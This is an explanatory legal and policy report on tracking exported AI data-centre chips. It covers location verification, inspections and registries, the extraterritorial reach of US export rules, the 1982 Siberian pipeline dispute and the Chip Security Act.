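# Tracking AI chips across borders: conflicts with sovereignty, data protection and privacy law

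## How AI chips are tracked after sale and which state powers that uses

AI chips are data-centre processors for training and running artificial intelligence models. The most powerful of them fall under export controls. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs those controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Tracking means trying to find out where a chip is after export, which firm controls it and who computes on it. An exported chip sits in another state (the host country), in a private firm's building, and often processes the data of that firm's customers. Every method of tracking it is therefore subject to some non-US law.

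The main motive for tracking chips is to prevent their diversion to China. Tim Scott, who chairs the US Senate Banking Committee, opened a hearing on 3 December 2026 by naming the routes that worry the committee's members: smuggling, intermediaries in third countries, and remote access, in which Chinese developers use chips in places like Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over a network (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Jensen Huang, who heads the chip designer Nvidia, had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* disputed this at the time. At the hearing, Huang told Scott that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

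*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard reason for tracking chips rather than software, even though software matters as much. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models, but a chip is a physical object that a government can count and a seller can withhold, and only a few firms make chips.

### From the designer to the tenant

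An AI chip may pass through several companies on its way to a data centre in Malaysia. Nvidia designs it in California, a foundry (typically TSMC in Taiwan) fabricates it, and a server maker such as Gigabyte, Dell or Super Micro builds it into a computer. The operator, meaning the firm that runs the data centre or owns the chips in it, may buy directly from the server maker or from a reseller that bought from a distributor. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a few large distributors and, below them, many small resellers scattered across the world. The operator then rents computing power to a tenant, whose computing job, with its code, data and model, is called the workload.

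Nvidia knows its own buyers but knows much less about who holds its chips after the first resale. Liability law helps explain this. Avellar and Grunewald note that Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they have "knowledge" of a planned diversion. Under BIS guidance, warning signs in a transaction create a duty to inquire, and an exporter may not deliberately keep itself ignorant. A seller therefore has much more reason to investigate its own buyers than their customers. Huang placed the leak "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

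A case from November 2026 shows how little a seller may know. Bloomberg reporters found the serial number of a Gigabyte rack in Chinese loan papers, where a Shanghai company had pledged the machine as collateral for 96 million yuan. They looked up the number in a public warranty database and got a model name matching a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Exporting these chips to China has always required a US licence. The rack can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once called such systems too big to smuggle. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that Gigabyte at first declined to name the buyer or the date of sale.

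Three days after Bloomberg published, Gigabyte said it had traced the serial numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, but did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte said it had obtained the export permits and a signed promise against resale to restricted destinations, which The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) also reports. The identification rests on documents, but Gigabyte's records match the loan papers, which is better evidence than most smuggling stories offer. The equipment was discovered because a borrower wrote a serial number on a form, not because a tracking system detected it.

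The seller can lose track of the chips earlier than this if the first buyer lies. Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) summarises an indictment in which US prosecutors accuse the owner of a Californian firm of telling manufacturers that servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore, then forwarding them to China. One purchase order cited in the indictment covered 27 servers for about $7.6 million. At the time, such hardware needed no US licence for those two destinations, so BIS would have had no licence application to examine.

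Chips can also be hard to track once they reach a data centre. Huang testified that customers often leave the computers in their boxes for weeks or months before setting them up. Nvidia tried to look inside boxes held by Megaspeed, a cloud firm based in Singapore, but Megaspeed blocked some of the checks. Nvidia then stopped selling to it. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. As a private seller, Nvidia could refuse further orders but could not make Megaspeed open the boxes it already had.

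A tenant can use AI chips in another country without moving them. Four Chinese nationals flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data to use on 300 servers that their employer had rented in a Malaysian data centre. Shilov, in *Malaysia investigates Chinese use of Nvidia-powered servers in the country*, estimated that the servers held at most 2,400 chips and thought the arrangement broke no Malaysian law. Every chip could have been at the location listed in its papers, and BIS could not have learned from that location how the chip was being used. This problem is part of the background to the remote-access rule that BIS issued in November 2026.

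### What the operator can see

How much an operator knows about a tenant depends on what it rents out.

In colocation, the landlord supplies the hall, power, cooling and network connection, and the customer brings its own servers. The landlord has floor plans, entry logs and an electricity meter, but normally no access to the machines. In bare-metal rental, the operator owns the servers and rents out whole machines, and the tenant controls the software from the operating system up. The operator can tell which machines the tenant has, for how long and how hard they are running, but usually not what they compute. A cloud operator also runs the software that divides the machines among tenants, so it keeps records of when each job started, how long it ran and how large it was. It may be technically able to see more unless encryption or the contract prevents it.

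All of these arrangements can apply to one chip at once. Its owner may keep it in a colocation data center and rent it as bare metal to a second firm, which sells cloud service to a third. An investigator who questions the data center's operator will then learn who owns the chip, but probably not who the cloud customer is.

### Five ways to check

A tracking regime can fill these gaps in five ways, and most proposals combine several of them.

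A chip registry records who holds each chip and is updated on every transfer. Sastry and colleagues listed an international registry as an option in 2024, and Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to keep one that tracks chips by serial number. BIS now has only fragments of such a record. Licence applications and export filings show what firms have shipped over time, but not what a data centre currently holds. The general recordkeeping rules do not cover inventory logs, and only data centres with "Validated End User" status, a special BIS approval, must keep them and report twice a year. A full registry would also need reports from foreign resellers, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that every country would cooperate.

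One way to verify a chip's location is to time its reply to a message from a server at a known place. The reply proves the chip's identity, and the delay sets an upper limit on its distance from the server, since no signal travels faster than light. A fast enough reply to a server in Malaysia shows that the chip is not in Shanghai. The chip must be switched on and connected, so the method cannot locate chips crated in a warehouse. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software offers a location check, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* reports. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location verification for exported AI chips.

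Inspectors can visit a site and compare the serial numbers on a sample of machines with the export papers and the operator's inventory. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of such visits as high, and of the ten methods they review, this is the only one they class as fully "invasive". Both ratings are their judgement, not test results. An auditor can instead direct the operator's staff through the hall by live video, which is cheaper but makes it easier for the operator to stage what the camera shows.

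Before a sale, the seller checks the customer by asking for its registered name, owners, directors, facility addresses and intended use, and comparing the answers with US lists of restricted parties. An operator can ask its tenants the same questions. A front company whose paperwork is in order will often pass, and a check on the day of sale cannot show what the buyer does a year later.

Examining workloads is the most intrusive method for the tenant, but how intrusive it is depends on what the auditor needs to know. An auditor can estimate how much computing a tenant has used from billing and allocation records, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed in use and the running time. Finding out what the tenant computed requires some access to the code, the data or the model. Sastry and colleagues proposed "privacy-preserving" monitoring for this purpose,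 but also warned of threats to personal privacy and leaks of commercial secrets.

### Making a rule and carrying it out

Under international law, prescriptive jurisdiction is a state's power to make rules about conduct, including some conduct abroad. Enforcement jurisdiction is the separate power to carry out those rules through official acts such as searches, seizures and arrests.

The classic authority is the Lotus case. In 1926 the French steamer Lotus struck a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch, and France protested that Turkey had no right to try him. The Permanent Court of International Justice, forerunner of the International Court of Justice, found for Turkey in 1927 on its president's casting vote. It held that states have wide freedom to apply their laws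 to events abroad unless a rule of international law forbids it. But without a rule that permits it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". Turkey had stayed within that limit because it arrested the officer in its own port.

Lawyers have criticised the court ever since for giving states so much freedom to make rules about conduct abroad, and a state that does so now usually points to some link, such as the nationality of the people involved or a threat to its security. The ban on official acts in another state's territory without its consent remains much more widely accepted.

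A rule can therefore be lawful even when the means of checking compliance is not. Suppose the United States may lawfully forbid a Malaysian reseller to send a chip on to Shanghai. Without sending an official to Malaysia, BIS can fine the reseller and cut it off from further supplies, and the Justice Department can indict its director and request extradition. But a US agent who goes to a warehouse in Johor and orders the staff to open the boxes is exercising US power on Malaysian territory, even if the rule being enforced is lawful. The reseller's consent does not make this lawful, because a private company cannot waive Malaysia's rights. Malaysia itself has to agree, through a treaty, a standing arrangement or permission for that one visit.

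BIS agents checked Megaspeed on site in June 2025 together with Singaporean law enforcement officers, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that once a foreign company owns the chips, tracking them may be unworkable without formal cooperation between governments.

The host country's officials have the power that BIS lacks, but they may not have the information. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister asked Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers. Malaysian law on re-export is also hard for outsiders to interpret. Companies have needed permits to export or tranship advanced US AI chips since July 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. However, The Rakyat Post reports that the government has admitted it has no specific law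 to stop physical re-export.

Private inspection may avoid the Lotus rule, because no state acts when Nvidia's staff visit a customer under the sales contract. Avellar and Grunewald would give much of the work to exporters and accredited auditors, mainly because BIS is short of money and staff. But if BIS orders the visit as a condition of the licence, accredits the auditor and receives the report, the host state can fairly argue that the US is enforcing its law through a contractor. The 1927 judgment does not resolve that argument, since it concerned a prosecution by a state's own authorities. It also does not settle whether sending a signal across a border counts as an exercise of power there.

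Data-protection law enters wherever the records concern people. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation supplies the usual vocabulary:

- Personal data is any information about an identified or identifiable living person.
- A controller is the party that decides why and how to process personal data.
- A processor is a party that handles the data on a controller's behalf.

A hospital that analyses patient records on rented chips is the controller of those records, and the cloud operator is normally its processor. The operator is also a controller for its own file of customer contacts. A foreign authority that asks the operator for "its data" may therefore be requesting information that the operator holds in two different legal roles.

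| Tracking act | Interest it mainly touches | Who holds the information |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Customers: who bought what from whom | Sellers, resellers, operators |
| Location verification by signal | Territory of the host country | Whoever runs the timing servers, and the operator |
| Inspection | Premises, and also territory if the inspector acts for a foreign state | Landlord and owner of the chips |
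| Customer checks | Customers: identity, ownership, intended use | Sellers and operators |
| Workload examination | Private computing | The tenant, and in part the operator |

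## How export law follows a chip into another country

The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply abroad mainly because of the item involved, whereas most laws that apply abroad do so because of the person involved, such as a citizen, a company or a suspect. Once an item is "subject to the EAR", it normally stays so when it changes owners, and every holder has to follow the rules, even those that have never dealt with an American company.

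An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. BIS's *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the regulations, treats BIS's authority over an item as separate from any licence requirement. An item needs a licence only if BIS has authority over it and another rule requires permission for the particular destination, buyer or use.

### Origin, content and technology

The simplest basis for US jurisdiction over a chip is its origin. Every US-origin item is subject to the EAR "wherever located", so a chip made in the United States is still covered after it is sold to a Malaysian firm and resold five times.

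Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product is subject to the EAR if controlled US-origin parts make up more than a set share of its value. The limit is 25 per cent for most destinations and 10 per cent for a few embargoed countries, such as Cuba and Iran. Suppose a Malaysian firm builds a machine worth $200,000 that contains $40,000 of controlled US parts. The US share is 20 per cent, so under this rule the firm may sell the machine to Thailand without regard to the EAR, but not to Iran. For some sensitive goods BIS has set the limit at zero, so a single US component makes the product subject to the EAR.

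The foreign direct product rule can cover a product with no US parts. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* defines a direct product as "the immediate product" made using a technology or software. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) counts more than a dozen versions of the rule. Each combines a test of how the item was made with a test of where, or to whom, it is going.

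In the version for advanced computing, a foreign-made chip meets the production test if it is the direct product of listed US technology or software, such as chip-design programs. It also meets the test if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is the direct product of listed US technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment, so few AI chips fall outside the test.

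The destination test now covers chips bound for "any location worldwide", so it no longer excludes anything. In November 2024, under BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, it covered only chips bound for listed countries, or for companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country (one under a US arms embargo, such as China). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept the worldwide scope when it formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026. That rule was the Biden administration's plan for worldwide chip licensing, and BIS never enforced it.

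The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) already contained the origin, de minimis and direct product claims. Since 2022, BIS has used them to regulate a larger share of one industry.

### From California to Thailand

Suppose a Californian company designs a chip and a Taiwanese foundry makes it. A Malaysian firm builds the chip into a server, and a Malaysian reseller sells the server to a data centre in Thailand.

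| Step | What it is under the EAR | Hook |
|---|---|---|
| The designer sends the chip design to Taiwan | Export of technology | US territory and US origin |
| The foundry makes the chip | Foreign production | Direct product rule |
| The foundry ships the chip to Malaysia | Reexport | Direct product rule, plus a licence requirement for Malaysia |
| The Malaysian firm builds the server | Incorporation into a foreign-made computer | Direct product rule, or de minimis share if the chip is of US origin |
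| The builder sells the server to a Malaysian reseller for a new user | In-country transfer | Authority over the server, plus the licence requirement for Malaysia |
| The reseller ships the server to Thailand | Reexport | Authority over the server, plus a licence requirement for Thailand |
| The Thai operator runs the server | Use under a licence | Licence conditions |

US jurisdiction over the chip depends mostly on its manufacture in Taiwan. A chip made there is not a US-origin item merely because it was designed in the United States. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that the agency needed the rule because manufacturers outside the United States use US software, technology or tools to make many of the advanced chips. Under a newer control, the foundry must also treat certain advanced logic chips as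 controlled data-centre chips unless it can show otherwise, and it needs a licence to hand them over if their designer lacks approved or authorised status. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers cannot obtain authorised status.

In Malaysia, the legal question is whether BIS has jurisdiction over the whole server. The de minimis calculation counts US-origin parts, so a chip made in Taiwan may not count towards the 25 per cent threshold even if it accounts for most of the server's price. The direct product rule fills that gap because it covers computers as well as chips, and a firm that builds a server around an American company's technical specifications is probably using listed US technology.

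Since 19 November 2026, a seller has needed a licence to send advanced AI chips "to or within" Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) sets out. Sales to companies with US headquarters are exempt if the seller reports them. The word "within" matters for tracking because it means BIS must approve a sale between two firms in Kuala Lumpur. The EAR define an in-country transfer as a change of end user or end use inside one foreign country, so a transfer can take place without the server being moved.

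A sale can also require a licence because of who owns the buyer. Since November 2023, BIS has required one for sales to firms headquartered in Group D:5 countries or Macau, wherever those firms operate, so the seller needs a licence if a company in Shanghai owns the Thai data centre. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this requirement in May.

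BIS can also use a licence to set rules for the recipient. In January 2026 it published conditions in the Federal Register for certain chip sales to China, including a requirement that the final recipient screen its own customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Under the November rule, even a seller who needs no licence must tell the recipient that certain later changes of use will require one, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). These changes can include a change of tenant.

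General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, finance, store, use, transport or service an item while knowing that an export violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. Suppose the Malaysian reseller ships a server to Thailand without a required licence. The Thai bank that lends against the server, the warehouse that stores it and the technician who repairs it would each break US law if they knew about the violation. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and Morgan Lewis describes a July 2025 settlement in which an exporter paid $140 million on that basis.

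### Is "the item is ours" a ground for jurisdiction?

At the end of this chain, a Malaysian firm sells a Thai buyer a Malaysian-built server containing a Taiwanese-made chip. The US government still says the sale needs its permission. States generally accept four grounds for a state to regulate such conduct: it happens on the state's territory, the state's nationals engage in it, it has effects inside the state, or it threatens the state's security or basic functions.

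The United States has territorial jurisdiction over the export of the design from California. Defenders of the EAR argue from this that a state that may forbid an export may also permit it on conditions, such as a ban on resale. This is a good argument for binding the foundry that received the design and agreed to the terms, but a much weaker one for binding a Thai buyer three sales later, who agreed to nothing and did nothing in the United States.

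People and companies have nationality. International law extends something like it to a few kinds of object: a ship has the nationality of its flag, and an aircraft that of the state where its owner registered it. States built these special regimes through treaties and long practice, and nothing similar exists for computers. The United States can use nationality to regulate Nvidia's own conduct in Malaysia. A buyer's Chinese parentage would give China, not the United States, a claim to jurisdiction based on nationality.

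American courts developed the effects ground largely in competition cases, where foreign companies met abroad to fix the prices that Americans paid. The effect had to be direct, substantial and foreseeable. A server resold in Thailand has no such effect in the United States. Harm would arise only if the server or its computing power reached China, someone there trained a useful model on it, and the Chinese military used that model.

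The protective ground fits best. States have traditionally used it against the counterfeiting of their currency and plots abroad against their security, and it does not require harm to have occurred already. BIS justifies the chip controls in similar terms, citing military modernisation and the design of weapons of mass destruction. But the ground has always been narrow. It could support a rule against selling AI chips to a Chinese weapons laboratory through Thailand. It is harder to use it to justify controls on every AI chip in the world, including one that a Thai university buys to study rice yields. BIS would answer that it must see all the sales to find the dangerous ones, an argument that has some merit but rests on convenience.

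The United States therefore has to justify the link it claims with "the item is ours" under one of the four headings, because that claim is not a recognised ground by itself. The strength of its case varies from step to step. European governments made much the same objection in 1982, when Washington tried to stop them from supplying a gas pipeline.

### The Siberian pipeline dispute

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was building a roughly 4,500-kilometre pipeline from the Urengoy gas field in Siberia to its western border, to sell gas to West Germany, France, Italy and others. European firms had contracts to supply the turbines and compressors, and many of these firms depended on American technology, above all turbine designs licensed from General Electric.

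After the Polish government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan held the Soviet Union responsible and, at the end of that month, stopped exports of American oil and gas equipment to it. European factories could still supply much of what the Soviet gas pipeline needed, so on 18 June 1982 he extended the embargo to foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled, and to equipment that independent foreign companies made under licence with US technology. Some of the affected contracts had already been signed, and the technology had reached Europe long before.

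The European Community sent Washington formal legal comments on 12 August. It argued that the United States was regulating European companies for what they did in Europe, since a company incorporated in a member state has that state's nationality, whoever owns the shares. The Community wrote that goods and technology have no nationality, and that no known rule of international law lets a state use them as a basis for jurisdiction over the people who hold them abroad. It cited a Hong Kong judgment from the 1950s and an Antwerp judgment from 1966, in which courts declined to extend American control to American goods that had been landed elsewhere. The Community also rejected the protective and effects principles as grounds for jurisdiction.

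Britain and France also acted against the embargo. On 2 August the British trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, ordered four companies not to comply with it, including the Scottish turbine maker John Brown Engineering. He acted under the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, an early blocking law. On 23 August the French government requisitioned the services of Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texan company, forcing it to deliver the compressors it had made. Three left Le Havre by ship on 26 August. The Commerce Department responded the same day by cutting Dresser France off from American goods and technology, and it later did the same to John Brown and others. Dresser's managers could not obey both governments. The American parent unsuccessfully asked a federal court in Washington for relief.

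The Dutch case was smaller but has had more lasting influence. According to Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*, the French company Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles had ordered 2,400 strings of geophones from Sensor Nederland for delivery to the Soviet Union. Geophones are ground sensors used to search for oil and gas. Sensor, a Dutch company with an American parent, refused to deliver because of the embargo, and the buyer sued in The Hague.

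In *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982), the District Court ruled for the buyer on 17 September and ordered Sensor to deliver. Dutch law governed the contract, so the court had to decide whether to give weight to the American order. It rejected nationality as a basis for American jurisdiction because Sensor was incorporated in the Netherlands and a 1956 treaty between the two countries recognised it as Dutch. The protective principle did not cover an American foreign-policy interest of this sort. The court also rejected the argument based on effects, because it could not see how a non-American company's sale of non-American goods to the Soviet Union would directly harm anything inside the United States.

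The judgment is often grouped with the Community's statement that goods carry no nationality, and its reasoning tends to support that statement. But the goods in the case did not originate in the United States, and the embargo applied because of who owned the seller, so the judge did not have to decide whether American law may still apply to an American-made product after a Dutch resale. It was also a ruling by one national court of first instance in summary proceedings, so a judge in Bangkok would give it some weight but would not be bound by it.

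Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982, less than five months after extending them. He said the allies had agreed on a tougher common approach to trade with the Soviet bloc, but France promptly denied being party to any such agreement. The Commerce Department withdrew its orders against the European companies, but the US government gave up none of its legal claims. In 1985 Congress restricted the use of new foreign-policy controls against existing contracts, but it left the reexport and direct product claims in place, and BIS has since built the chip controls on them.

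A control on processors for weapons design is easier to justify on the protective ground than a punishment for martial law in Poland. But the complaint about changing the rules after delivery has returned, because under the November 2026 rule, chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need a new authorisation if the operator starts using them differently.

### Contract, habit and loss of supply

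The usual American reply to complaints about extraterritoriality is that buyers consent. On this view, a firm that accepts US export terms to get US technology has little reason to object when it is held to those terms. Gigabyte's Malaysian customer, for instance, had signed a promise not to resell to restricted destinations.

Basing jurisdiction on contractual consent has two problems. A contract binds only its parties, while the EAR also bind later buyers, who may have signed nothing. And, as with inspections, a company's consent does not waive its government's rights. The European Community made that second point in 1982, when US rules relied on clauses in which European licensees had accepted US export controls. It objected to governments using private agreements as tools of foreign policy. Morgan Lewis also warns that Chinese companies may be unable to acknowledge by contract that US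 export controls apply to them. It suggests a neutral clause in which each side promises to provide accurate information for the other's legal compliance, which solves the drafting problem but not the jurisdictional one.

The better legal defense of American reexport rules is that allied governments have lived with them for decades, and under international law a state's long silence can count as acceptance. Companies in allied countries routinely ask Washington for permission to move goods between third countries. But the acceptance has to come from states, and much of this practice is compliance by companies that fear losing their suppliers. States have also objected at times. In 1982 the European Community protested in writing against American controls, two governments ordered companies to disobey them, and the United States withdrew them. A fair reading is that allies tolerate the ordinary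 reexport rules for sensitive goods but have never accepted the general principle behind them.

The legal argument seems to matter little in practice, because BIS can restrict supplies to a foreign company without sending agents abroad or needing a foreign court to cooperate. It keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and other bodies, and anyone who wants to supply a listed party with items subject to the EAR needs a licence, which BIS may well refuse. Morgan Lewis classes the Entity List prohibition as strict liability, so suppliers cannot plead ignorance. Most of the 140 entities BIS added in December 2024 were Chinese, but Mondaq notes that they included Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean companies.

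An Entity List designation could be worse than a fine for a data-centre operator that depends on Nvidia chips. Commerce is aiming the same pressure at governments. It has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions and Entity List designations, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

A state may generally refuse to trade, so cutting off supply is to that extent a lawful form of pressure. But for some parties on the Entity List, BIS also applies special versions of the direct product rule, which bar a factory in Taiwan or South Korea from supplying them with certain goods it made using American technology. The sanction then relies on the same disputed claim over foreign-made goods that it is supposed to enforce. It works because the foreign factory also needs American suppliers.

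It would work less well on a firm that had an alternative, or whose government was prepared to order it to disobey. The European companies of 1982 had such governments, which held out longer than Washington did, although the companies suffered real losses from the American orders. A Malaysian operator in 2026 is in a weaker position, because the best chips come from American designers and the Malaysian government has shown no wish to compel anyone to defy the EAR.

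### China's version

In October 2025 China applied the same technique to its rare earths. Its Ministry of Commerce announced that companies outside China would need its permission to export or transfer products containing more than 0.1 per cent Chinese rare-earth material, measured by value according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). This is a de minimis rule with a threshold 250 times lower than the usual American one. The requirement also covered products made with Chinese technology for extracting or processing rare earths, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025), which makes it a direct product rule as well. The ministry would not license sales to military users or to companies on its own control lists, and it required all paperwork to be in Chinese.

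Trump responded by threatening a 100 per cent tariff and a ban on exports of critical software. Relying on the European argument of 1982 would have been awkward for him, because that argument applies equally to the EAR.

Both governments then bargained with their legal claims over other countries' companies by suspending some of their rules. China suspended the October rules for a year on 7 November 2025. Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) connects this to an American delay of the Affiliates Rule, which would have extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties. BIS suspended that rule through 9 November 2026, and Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025) notes that the suspension order provided for its return on 10 November.

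China has suspended its October rules but not repealed them. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 the ministry extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The wider trade truce expires the same day. China has separately suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The licensing rules for seven rare earths that China introduced in April 2025 were not part of the October package, and Antena 3 reported that they stayed in force when China suspended it. If the suspension of the October rules lapses in January, a Malaysian firm with enough Chinese rare-earth material in its servers could need permission from both Washington and Beijing to sell one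 rack to Thailand.

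## Checking a chip's location by signals sent across borders

BIS can act on an illegal reexport only after it learns that the chip has moved. One way to find out is to send the chip a message and time its reply. The exchange takes a few thousandths of a second, and no inspector has to travel. But it makes a machine in the host country respond to a request from abroad, and lawyers disagree about when that amounts to an official act on foreign soil.

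### How a delay limits a distance

The method needs a server at a known place, often called a landmark, and a chip in which the manufacturer has installed a secret signing key. The server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its key and sends back the signature. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance or replay an old one.

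No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance from the server is at most

d = ct/2

where t is the round-trip time and c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. The formula divides by two because the signal covers the distance twice.

If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 × 5 / 2 = 750 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not in mainland China. But a circle with a radius of 750 kilometres around Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur, much of Sumatra and the southern tip of Thailand, so the reply time does not show which country the chip is in, let alone which building. Moving a chip from Johor in Malaysia to the Indonesian island of Batam is a reexport under the EAR, but it would barely change the reply time.

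Almost all errors in the measurement make the chip look further away than it is. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables take detours, and the chip needs time to sign. If the network is congested and the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the limit rises to 4,500 kilometres, and the check can't rule out that the chip is in Shanghai. The tester can repeat the exchange and keep the fastest reply, or use several servers and look at where their circles overlap.

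The server also has to be close to the chip. A server in California is more than 13,000 kilometres from Malaysia, and a circle of that radius around California also covers China. A US check on chips in Malaysia therefore depends on servers in Malaysia or a neighbouring country.

A smuggler might put a relay in Malaysia that forwards the challenge to a chip in Shanghai. The relay would fool a system that checks only network addresses, but not one that measures response time, because the extra trip delays the reply. Extracting the chip's signing key works much better, because the smuggler can then load it into an ordinary computer in Malaysia, which will answer promptly while the chip runs in Shanghai. The method therefore depends on how well the chip protects its key.

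Chips in storage cannot respond to location checks, and neither can chips on the isolated networks that some banks and government laboratories use for security. A chip that does not respond may be in its box, broken, cut off from the internet or in China. A law that relies on this method has to specify what happens when a chip does not respond.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering such a law since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before it is exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. Licence holders would have to promptly report any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached a different user or showed signs of tampering.

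The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft from that July, doubled the main deadline and listed audits and company certifications as alternatives to signals. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes its main provisions and objects to the longer deadlines. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered another version for the annual defence bill in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

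| | May 2025, Senate bill | March 2026, House committee | June 2026, House amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the mechanism | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What it must do | Verify location | Show whether the chip has gone to a destination of concern, "to the maximum extent practicable" | The same, so far as Commerce's own recommendations support it |
| Reports of problems | Licence holders must make them, from 180 days | The final rule must require them, within one year | The final rule may require them, within one year |
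| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

The June version covers data-centre AI chips and the computers that contain them. It leaves out central processing units, network switches and anything not designed or marketed for data centres. Commerce would report to Congress within 210 days on the mechanisms it planned to use, propose regulations within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year.

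An exporter could satisfy the June version through a signal sent by software or firmware to a "trusted landmark server", periodic on-site audits, or periodic statements by a US-headquartered company that all its chips are accounted for. Commerce could also accept a statement from another company it considered reliable, or a different method that gave "significant confidence". It could set different requirements for different regions and companies, so an American cloud firm in Johor might be allowed to sign a statement while a nearby Malaysian competitor had to use location signals.

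The duty to supply information would also apply to companies that need no export licence. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which analyses the March version of the bill, the Congressional Budget Office expects these companies to have the information at hand. It estimates that BIS would need ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031.

The June wording of the bill provides that nothing in the section may be construed to "direct" Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch is a feature that lets someone disable a chip remotely. The clause does not forbid Commerce from requiring one, and a neighbouring clause preserves Commerce's enforcement powers under other laws. The section also says that it does not direct Commerce to mandate physical changes to the hardware. Supporters and outside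 analysts have described the kill-switch clause as a ban. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, says that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an early draft as prohibiting features that disable a chip without due process.

The Senate bill directed Commerce to "prioritize confidentiality" when adding stronger mechanisms. The June version adds cybersecurity to that instruction. It also requires Commerce to explain how its rules will work in countries with data localisation or data privacy laws, and to be flexible where those laws call for it. That clause does not address sovereignty. Both versions let Commerce verify a chip's ownership and location abroad "in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate", and neither requires the host country's consent.

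The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports. According to Eastland, whose sources took part in or knew of the private talks, by 4 December Senator Scott had given the last approval needed to include the Chip Security Act in the final package, and negotiators had changed the Act's text very little. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

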